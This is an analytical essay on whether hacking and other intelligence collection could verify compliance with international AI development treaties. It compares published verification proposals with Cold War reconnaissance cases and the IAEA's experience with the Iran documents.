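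The third clause deals with false records and accepts that access may end at any time. The main difficulty is enforcement, because the verifying state could not complain about a forged record without revealing that it had broken in. It would then have to show that somebody forged the record to mislead it. Some governments might also refuse to sign a text that is so plainly based on the assumption that their rivals will hack them. The burden on laboratories would be fairly small, because they could still use fake code and fake weights as bait for thieves. They would have to give up only false versions of the records that bear on the treaty limits, and any serious agreement would already forbid them to show those false versions to inspectors.

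Silence seems the worst of the three choices, because it postpones the argument until a government has just found a foreign intruder in one of its laboratories. An agreement could combine the other two by excluding hacking from the protected means of verification while still forbidding anyone to forge treaty records, regardless of who might read them.

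## What an intrusion could prove about compliance

Suppose an intelligence service enters a rival's cluster undetected and without legal objection, and copies job records that show no training run above the treaty limit. Its government still has to decide how much weight to give those records as evidence. It would face the same problem if the records suggested a violation.

### Four things to find out

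An agreement like the MIRI draft would raise four factual questions. How large are the training runs at known sites, and what are they for? Does either side have undeclared data centers? Has anyone continued restricted research? Has anyone stolen a model, or passed one to someone who should not have it?

| Question | Observation from outside | Intrusion | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs at known sites | A rough ceiling, from power use | Chips, hours and job names, if the records are true | The same records, plus checks on the chips |
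| Undeclared sites | Large ones, if nobody hides them | Leads from suppliers, utilities or officials | Can confirm a suspicion but seldom starts one |
| Restricted research | Almost nothing | Code, notes and messages on connected machines | Code reviews and interviews at declared laboratories |
| Stolen or transferred models | Almost nothing | A copy, if the intruder looks in the right place | Copies on declared machines |

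Published surveys of verification methods give hacking a small role in answering these questions. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods and class five as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They apply the term to anything a state can do without the suspected state's approval. This is broader than the treaty usage because it includes non-technical sources such as whistleblowers, but they still leave hacking out. They come closest when they remark that a state might obtain data on a rival's electricity grid through espionage.

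Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list cyber operations against AI developers, data centers and chip producers, but say very little about them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only two, Scher and Thiergart's and one by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), included cyber or signals intelligence as a way to detect hidden computing capacity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make national intelligence the last of six layers of verification. They note that it has precedents and may not need the rival's cooperation, but that it is adversarial, hard for third parties to check, and of unclear effectiveness.

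Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that hacking can reveal important information but is unlikely to provide reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. They conclude that unilateral methods alone could not reliably verify rules on AI development. They think states could not currently verify limits on data center computation by any means, but probably could after five years of serious work.

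### Where hacking helps and where it does not

Hacking is most useful for measuring training runs at a known site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a cluster of 10,000 would draw about 13. If the building draws 13 megawatts but the job records list only 2,000 busy chips, which would need less than 3, then either the records are incomplete or something else in the building is using the power.

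A laboratory could defeat this check by recording a run of 3 × 10^24 operations as thirty jobs of 10^23, each small enough for the MIRI draft to allow with approval. The job records might not show that each job continued training the same model. To find that out, the service would need the code or the copies of the model saved between jobs, so the log case would turn into the weights case. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread one training run over several data centers with little loss of efficiency, in which case the service might have to break into all of them.

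Inspectors could do more with the same records than an intruder could. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with an inventory, look for tampering, and rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether it gives the declared result. Wasil and colleagues warn that a host could doctor its logs for inspectors too, but an inspector can ask to see the machine that produced them.

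Finding undeclared sites is harder, because hackers cannot break into a data center they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This estimate rests on one study, whose software detected every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container that has no distinctive cooling equipment. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected. They note that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million.

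A government with that many chips could put them in several places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could work on the seabed, though maintaining them would be extremely difficult. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to use, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

Hackers could look for such a site indirectly, in a utility's billing records, a builder's drawings or a ministry's email. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies to try to penetrate rival agencies and militaries for evidence of cheating. Hacking these targets might well work better than hacking laboratories. But a defense ministry's email contains far more than evidence about a treaty, so this kind of hacking would have great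 difficulty meeting the SALT condition that the collector's purpose be verification.

Restricted research can be very hard to detect from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

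Hackers can copy researchers' notes, code and results. Among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, Scher ranks intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets second only to whistleblowers for exposing covert projects. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Stolen research files would still need interpretation, and experts have more room to disagree about whether a new training method falls under a ban than about a count of chip-hours.

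Stolen or transferred models are the hardest to trace, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. An intruder on a foreign server could check for a particular model without taking it, by computing a short digital fingerprint of each large file and comparing it with the original's. But even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, and finding no match on one server doesn't rule out a copy on another.

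Most of these difficulties arise because a service learns something definite when it finds a forbidden training run, but when it finds none, it has only searched some of the places where one could be. Harack and colleagues mention that the finite number of chips makes this easier, since the more of them a verifier can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. Job records from a large cluster would help with that accounting if they were genuine.

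### Whether progress toward superintelligence is observable

Jason Ross Arnold is more pessimistic in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), where he criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain), and the threat of sabotage to deter such attempts. Arnold objects that this requires each state to know how close its rivals are.

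He gives four reasons why it might not know. States can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for an intelligence service to follow. The work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying may also raise tensions, since the files that reveal a rival's progress could help the spy's own country catch up. A rival could make all this worse by publishing false information that understates its progress.

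Arnold worries about both false positives and false negatives. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead, or American spies might miss a powerful new model design. Arnold's main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, whose performance at low cost surprised American officials and developers in January 2025.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already accepted part of this, writing that states need ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. They also wrote that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development may need less centralization or less computing power. Arnold replies that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

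A stronger argument for fixed treaty limits is that they are easier to check than the capabilities a state must judge under MAIM. A government verifying compliance with the MIRI draft would only have to establish that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computation, which accurate job records could have shown. It would not have to predict how capable the model would be. This argument holds only while the limit is a good guide to danger. If algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually be able to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^24 operations. The treaty's parties would then have to lower the limit, or the verifier would have to judge research and capabilities directly and would face Arnold's problem again.

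His point about speed also applies to treaties. Since a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in about three days, an intruder who gets in once a month would probably learn of a violation after the model was finished, too late to respond.

Imperfect detection may still deter cheating. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, notes that a verification method can reduce harm if it leaves potential violators unsure whether they will be caught. A government that fears hackers might keep a secret project off all outside networks, which would slow the project even if no hacker ever looked for it.

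### What an alarm or a silence is worth

A worked example shows how far each result should change a government's mind. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a government suspects its rival of cheating in 1,000 situations. The rival is cheating in 100 of them, so the chance of a violation before any intrusion is 10 percent. The intrusion raises an alarm in 70 percent of the cases where the rival is cheating. It also raises one in 10 percent of the cases where the rival is complying, perhaps because a large inference job looks like training.

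| Result | Cheating | Innocent | Chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 90 | 70 of 160, or about 44% |
| Silence | 30 | 810 | 30 of 840, or about 3.6% |
| Alarm, if a cheating rival controls what the intruder sees | 20 | 90 | 20 of 110, or about 18% |
| Silence, if a cheating rival controls what the intruder sees | 80 | 810 | 80 of 890, or about 9% |

Even after an alarm, the rival is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Innocent cases are so common to begin with that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. An alarm would therefore justify asking questions, but hardly a public accusation or an attempt at sabotage.

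Silence is more informative at first, since it cuts the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 3.6. But in the last two rows, the rival has found the intruder and shows him clean records when it cheats, so the chance that a violation raises an alarm falls from 70 percent to 20. Silence then lowers the chance of a violation only to 9 percent, though a service that does not realize the rival has found its intruder will still report 3.6. If the service thinks there is an even chance that a cheating rival controls the records, it should expect an alarm for 45 percent of violations, and silence leaves about a 6.4 percent chance of a violation.

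An alarm is much more useful if it leads to an independent check. Suppose inspectors visit after every alarm in the first row, and they find proof in 80 percent of the cases with a violation and wrongly think they have found it in 5 percent of the cases without one. A finding raises the chance of a violation to about 93 percent, and a clean inspection lowers it to about 14 percent. These figures assume that errors in the alarm and the inspection are independent. If a rival prepared the same false records for both, the inspection would be much less useful.

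The arithmetic does not determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not scientific findings. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

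### Why stolen evidence is hard to use

A government that obtains a true record of a violation must then decide whether to use it. If it shows the record to the rival, the rival's laboratory can work out which machine the record came from, find the intruder's route and close it. The government may therefore prefer to wait and collect more, as intelligence services often do. But the violation continues while it waits, and a training run that lasts days may finish before the government acts.

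The rival can also say that the record is a fake, forged by the intelligence service that produced it or by a third country that wanted the agreement to fail. A job record is a few lines of text that anyone could type, whereas the aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba that the United States showed the UN Security Council in October 1962 would have been hard to fake at the time. The service would find it hard to prove the record is real without revealing how it got in.

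Other governments would have little evidence to judge by. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. This is reasonable for detection, but a government that wants to catch its rival may also want to exaggerate what it finds. Even complete trust in the intelligence service might not be enough to convince a third government. With the error rates in the first two rows of the example, an initial suspicion of 2 percent would rise to only 12.5 percent after an alarm. The third government's opinion could matter if it sat on the MIRI draft's executive council, which must agree to any challenge inspection.

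Cryptographic commitments could help authenticate stolen records. Harack and colleagues describe these as short codes that let someone prove later that a piece of data hasn't changed since an earlier date, without revealing the data at the start. If laboratories had to lodge such codes for their job records with the treaty's technical body, a match would show that the laboratory had produced the stolen record. A record that matched none of the codes would remain ambiguous, because it could come from a second, secret set of records or the accuser could have made it up.

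### The documents on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, has more experience with this problem than any other international body. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. It also has good reason to be cautious about the intelligence it receives. The United States gave it documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger, and in March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were not authentic.

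In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA files, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. The agency called this material the "alleged studies" and asked Iran to explain it. Iran called the documents forgeries and asked for copies. The agency often could not provide them, because it did not have some of the documents itself and the governments that supplied others would not let it share them. It complained in its reports that these restrictions made it harder to discuss the evidence with Iran.

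The IAEA responded by checking whether its sources agreed. In November 2011 it reported that it had received information from more than ten member states and had compared it with procurement records, interviews and its own findings. It judged the information "overall, credible" because the technical details, people, organizations and dates were consistent.

Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who led IAEA inspections in Iraq, argued that the 2011 report contained little solid evidence about the years after 2004 and relied on material whose authenticity the agency had not established. The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the laptop documents were fabrications, partly because the drawings showed a missile nose cone that Iran had already replaced. ElBaradei, who left the agency in 2009, wrote in his memoir that its experts had questioned the authenticity of documents Israel supplied that year.

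These objections weakened the evidence but did not show that all of it was false. Consistency is weaker evidence if several governments got their information from the same place, or if a forger knew what the genuine documents contained. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

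Intelligence was most persuasive when inspectors could use it to decide where to look, because other countries could then accept the laboratory results without trusting the source of the tip. In September 2018 Israel publicly identified a building in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear warehouse, and Iran denied it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The agency later said Iran had no technically credible explanation for them.

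Intelligence about a data center could direct inspectors in the same way, but they might find much less. The uranium particles were still in Turquzabad after someone had apparently emptied the building. A finished training run leaves no residue on the chips, and the laboratory can delete its job records and move the model elsewhere. Inspectors would have to arrive during the run or rely on records the laboratory could not alter, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings.

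## Whether intelligence calmed or fed the Cold War arms race

Tolerating a rival's spies would be easier to defend if spying made both sides less afraid. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that reconnaissance satellites had this effect during the Cold War, because they ended a dangerous shortage of information about the Soviet Union and so allowed the United States to take a less belligerent view of it.

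Claims that intelligence calmed or fed the arms race often conflate three effects. Accurate information might make a government less afraid of its rival without leading it to build fewer weapons. It might also make a treaty possible even if both governments stay afraid. Finally, a spy service that steals a weapon design helps its own country build the weapon. The evidence is strongest for the first effect, decent for the second, and clear in at least one case for the third.

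### The bomber gap

American officials knew very little about Soviet forces in the early Cold War. Muszyński-Sulima writes that their newest maps of some Soviet regions dated from Tsarist times, and that the KGB caught most of the agents the Americans sent in. Officials tended to assume the worst. In October 1950 the CIA warned President Truman that the Soviets were preparing for "major hostilities". Some military leaders and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and Truman's journals suggest that he considered it.

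By the mid-1950s many Americans believed that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range bombers. The Soviets encouraged this belief in a "bomber gap" with a flypast in Moscow in July 1955, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) treats as a classic bogus display. By most accounts, the same Bison bombers flew over the crowd more than once. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but they had fewer than 200.

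The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. By July 10 it had photographed nine long-range bomber bases in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union without finding a Bison bomber at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. This did not prove that the Soviets had stopped building bombers, but the C&E Museum credits the photographs with letting the White House turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. It is one of the few cases where spying seems to have directly prevented an arms purchase.

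The U-2 photographs reassured only the people allowed to know about them. When the CIA lowered its bomber figures that November without naming its source, members of Congress who had never heard of the plane suspected someone had adjusted the numbers for political reasons.

### The missile gap

The next scare was over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviets announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. According to the introduction to David (2020), American intelligence missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough, including these two, before it had reconnaissance satellites.

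The American estimates of Soviet ICBM strength then fell sharply as evidence came in.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Period it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Historians usually put the true number at about six or fewer.

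The early estimates were so wrong because American radars and listening posts could follow missile tests but not show how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. According to the CIA paper, analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the Pentagon needed them for planning. The analysts had seen so little of the country that they reasonably decided a lack of evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of missiles. They then assumed a large, steady buildup. In fact, the Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

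Institutional interests widened the disagreement. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest figures came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat.

The U-2 could not settle the matter, because it never photographed most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, when he most needed the information, partly because they provoked Soviet complaints and partly because he hoped for arms talks.

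In August 1960, the first fully successful CORONA satellite returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Many suspected sites had turned out to contain no ICBMs. The Air Force still dissented, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers.

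Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for American and British intelligence, reported in the spring of 1961 that very few Soviet ICBMs were operational and that Khrushchev was bluffing. The official estimate fell sharply only after the photographs supported him.

The photographs also contained bad news, strongly supporting an earlier estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO's European members. Washington was relieved because the Soviet ICBM force was small. If the Soviets had built 200 ICBM launchers, the same satellites would have confirmed Washington's worst fears.

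Reassuring intelligence did not stop the buildup either. President Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles, but he still approved 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs after learning that the United States was ahead. The Air Force had wanted many more, so the new estimates may have restrained him somewhat. The Soviets had 105 to 120 operational launchers by October 1963, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

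Washington also used the discovery against Moscow. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said in a public speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev had spent four years claiming the opposite. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, though he also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. If they are right, the information that calmed Washington also helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

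### The Paris summit of 1960

The U-2 had already done diplomatic damage. After the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960, the American government said that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev let the story stand for a few days, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered parts of the spying equipment. Eisenhower took responsibility for the flights.

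The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris two weeks after the shootdown. Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, promise to end them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had suspended them and would not resume them, but he refused to apologize. Khrushchev left and withdrew his invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. In June the Soviet delegation walked out of a ten-nation disarmament conference in Geneva.

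It is hard to say what the summit would have achieved. The governments were far apart on Berlin, and Khrushchev had begun taking a harder public line before the U-2 came down. A nuclear test ban was a better prospect, but negotiations on it made little progress for the next two years. The shootdown probably reduced the chance of an earlier agreement, though nobody can know by how much.

Soviet leaders had known about the U-2 flights since 1956 without breaking off relations. But in 1960 the Soviets captured a pilot, the United States put out a false cover story, and the American president then defended the flights in public. After that, Khrushchev would have found it difficult to continue as before in front of his own generals and his Chinese allies, who already accused him of being soft on the West.

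Eisenhower understood part of the risk. According to the Air Force museum, he thought the Soviets would treat a flight by a military pilot as an act of war, so the pilots left the military to fly for the CIA. This did little to help him after the Soviets imprisoned one of them in Moscow.

### How satellites made SALT possible

By the late 1960s, American analysts trusted their satellites enough to report that something had not happened. The Space Review quotes a 1968 report that said the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history, the analysts were confident that CORONA satellites would have photographed any new complex.

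Richard Helms, the CIA director, said in 1972 that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the SALT negotiations and sign the resulting treaty. He was opening a classified museum display honoring the CORONA spy satellite program, so he was unlikely to play down its importance. There is better evidence from 1969, when the administration canceled HEXAGON, a new satellite that would search large areas in finer detail, to save money. It reversed the decision after CIA papers showed that American proposals for SALT relied on HEXAGON being available to verify compliance.

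The people who ran the satellites were less confident than the negotiators. In January 1971 an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) wrote that Major Coyle, its representative on the verification group, needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". Coyle complained that other agencies were describing what the NRO's satellites could do without consulting it.

One problem was how to verify a ban on testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO compared the objects' time and place of release, weight, propulsion and air resistance, and concluded that none of these differed enough between film capsules and warheads to support a precise, verifiable ban. A treaty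 loose enough to allow the satellites could therefore have allowed disguised weapon tests too. Another obstacle was that the United States was ahead in MIRVs and many officials wanted to keep the lead.

SALT I froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Defense's *SALT II*, but it did not limit warheads, restrict MIRVs, or prevent either side from improving its missiles. Harris warned in his 1976 draft that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify even when other things matter more. Critics cited in the Defense Department history argue that the SALT ceilings made the arms race worse. With launchers capped, each side had more reason to put extra warheads on each missile, which made the missile both more useful in a first strike and a more tempting target for one.

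This history attributes the decision to negotiate to strategic parity, when each side could retaliate after a surprise attack. That explanation is compatible with Helms's, since parity gave Washington a reason to want a treaty and satellites gave it a way to check one without inspectors. Satellites were probably necessary for SALT I, but they also favored limits on things that could be counted in photographs. An AI agreement that limits chips and training runs could likewise shift competition toward research that is harder to count.

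### When both sides of an argument have the same data

Better intelligence collection did little to resolve disputes about what a weapon could do or what the Soviets intended. The dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air defense missile, lasted for years after American satellites photographed its launch sites. The SA-5 could shoot down aircraft, but some Americans feared it could also stop nuclear warheads, or that the Soviets could upgrade it to do so.

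Sayre Stevens, a CIA official involved in the debate, later wrote that the intelligence agencies had always thought the SA-5 was an anti-aircraft system. In his account, the pressure to believe otherwise came mainly from "defense technologists" outside those agencies. The suspicion still mattered, because the Pentagon cited possible Soviet defenses as a reason to build MIRVs, whose extra warheads could overwhelm them.

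In June 1970, during the SALT talks, a Soviet official told the Americans that turning the SA-5 into a missile defense would require replacing almost all of its components. Stevens thought this largely settled the matter. The Soviets had an obvious interest in saying so, but the official's statement matched what the CIA had been telling American officials for years. The statement came too late to affect the first American MIRVs, which entered service that month.

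The ABM Treaty did not completely end the worry. In August 1972 Allen, by then a general, warned that the United States would have great difficulty identifying a missile defense system that the Soviets had disguised as air defense. Tests of such a system might not transmit any data for American receivers to intercept.

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush invited outside experts to challenge the agency's annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, using the same intelligence as its analysts. The most influential group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It concluded that the CIA had paid too little attention to Soviet military doctrine, and that the Soviets sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

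Pipes's complaint was reasonable, since the CIA had underestimated during the 1960s how many ICBMs the Soviets would eventually build, and its analysts may have assumed too readily that Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. But several of Team B's claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they actually had. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

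This repeated the reasoning behind the missile gap, but with much less excuse, because American intelligence was now far better. Team B's findings soon reached the press, and opponents of arms control used them against SALT II. In 1983 the CIA concluded that it had itself been overestimating the growth of Soviet military spending since 1976. People could count silos in satellite photographs and still disagree about what the silos were for.

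### Atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets is the best example of spying that sped up the arms race. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was essentially a copy of it.

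In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway, who had much better access to Soviet evidence, puts the saving at one or two years. The saving may have been closer to one year, because a uranium shortage also held the program back and the physicists still had to check the stolen data and build the factories. By 1951 the Soviets had tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their first.

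Even a year's difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb mattered politically. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, but in September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific detected fallout from a Soviet test. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The Soviet test was the main reason, though word of Fuchs's confession had reached Washington only days before the order. The evidence from the aircraft was correct and had been collected lawfully, outside Soviet territory, but it still accelerated the arms race.

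Hall said later that he had acted because he feared an American nuclear monopoly. The spies helped end that monopoly sooner, which may have made an American preventive war less likely. It may also have brought forward the parity that led to SALT, but parity came two decades later and depended far more on Soviet missile factories than on Fuchs. In the meantime both countries built thousands of nuclear weapons.

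Stealing an AI model's weights would probably save a government a larger share of the work than stealing the bomb's design saved the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers still needed a reactor and plutonium, whereas a government that copies a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to find signs of a surprise attack. The program was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet officers abroad received lists of things to watch, such as how many lights were on at night in government ministries and whether hospitals were collecting more blood.

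Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, described how this created false alarms. He and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs they were told to look for, and Moscow treated the reports as confirmation. Watching for signs such as lit windows was mostly harmless in itself. The damage came from the assumption that an attack was coming and from officers' fear of reporting that they had found nothing.

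The year 1983 was already tense. On September 1 the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On September 26 sunlight reflected from clouds caused their early-warning satellites to report the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviets raised the alert level of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

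Historians disagree about how close the superpowers came to war in 1983. A 1990 review for President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisory board, made public in 2015, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. Nate Jones, who helped get the review released, also considers the danger serious. The CIA, however, had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. Simon Miles, who studied archives from the former Soviet bloc, argued in 2020 that RYAN was barely working in 1983 and that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise.

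Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that Moscow was about to launch its missiles. But most Soviet military records from that month are still closed, and leaders can be frightened without being ready to attack. RYAN probably made Soviet fears somewhat worse, though it is much less clear that it nearly caused a war.

Spies inside the other side's institutions may have helped reduce tensions. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported during the exercise that NATO was not preparing to attack, though this account depends heavily on his own word. Gordievsky told the British how worried Moscow seemed, and the British told Washington. His warning may have influenced President Reagan's more conciliatory tone in 1984, though Reagan had other reasons to change his tone.

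### Satellites and serious disputes

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested the calming effect of reconnaissance satellites statistically. They looked at pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and recorded whether either state had such satellites and whether the two had a high-casualty militarized dispute. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. High-casualty disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

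In an article for the Lowy Institute, the researchers report that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They think satellites work by making surprise attacks harder. A state that knows its rival is watching cannot expect to mass an army unseen, and the rival has less reason to strike first out of fear.

Their explanation depends on satellites being hard to stop even when the target knows about them. In cyber espionage, they say, a target that discovers an intrusion fixes the vulnerability, and the spy loses access. A military advantage that everyone can see is more likely to lead to concessions than to war, but a spy who finds a secret weakness in a rival's defenses is tempted to save it for an attack, because mentioning it in negotiations would prompt the rival to repair it.

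The study gives limited support to the claim that satellites are calming. The countries that built them were mostly rich and powerful, and many also had nuclear weapons, which could have kept them out of serious wars anyway. Controlling for national power only partly solves this problem. The spread of satellites also coincided with other changes in world politics. And because the study measures deadly disputes, it provides little evidence about arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly while building more warheads than ever.

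### What made collection calming or inflaming

The Cold War cases differ in several ways that seem relevant to hacking.

| Collection | Where it happened | What it took | Whether both sides could do it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | Orbit | Counts of weapons | Yes, from 1962 | Less American fear, and a way to verify SALT |
| U-2 | Soviet airspace | Counts of weapons | No | Less American fear, then a failed summit |
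| Penkovskiy | Inside the Soviet military | Secret documents and reports | Yes | Helped correct the missile gap |
| Atomic spies | Inside American laboratories | A weapon design | In principle, but the Soviets had more to gain | A faster Soviet bomb |
| RYAN | Mostly foreign capitals | Supposed signs of attack | Yes | Probably more Soviet fear |

The most important distinction seems to be between counting weapons and copying their designs, because a copied design directly helps the thief build the weapon. A count can also lead to an arms buildup, as the detection of the Soviet test did, but this depends on what the count shows. Reading an AI developer's logs is a form of counting, whereas stealing its model weights is copying.

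Entering a rival's territory or institutions to gather intelligence sometimes reduced fear. Penkovskiy's information helped to reassure Washington, and Rupp's may have done the same for Moscow. But entry also gives the target something to resent and usually a way to retaliate. The Soviets tried and shot Penkovskiy, and the U-2 flights, whose photographs were at least as accurate as his information, caused a diplomatic crisis.

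Spy satellites became easier to accept once both the United States and the Soviet Union had them. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies plan, under which each country would have let the other photograph it from the air. Muszyński-Sulima notes that the Soviets stood to gain less because their spies already had good access to the United States. Once the Soviets had their own satellites, they tacitly accepted American ones, and each side then had something to lose if satellites were interfered with. The United States and China can both hack, so in this respect hacking is more like satellites than Open Skies, although the country whose AI laboratories are ahead has more to lose from it.

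Public exposure turned the U-2 from an irritation into a crisis, and Gilpatric's speech had a similar effect on the missile gap. Satellites were less contentious. Each government knew that the other had them, but the United States did not officially admit to using them for photography until 1978. This secrecy also had drawbacks. According to The Space Review, a Soviet missile defense radar near Moscow once illuminated an American satellite, and the State Department wanted to protest, since it could have treated this as interference. The NRO did not want to reveal that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

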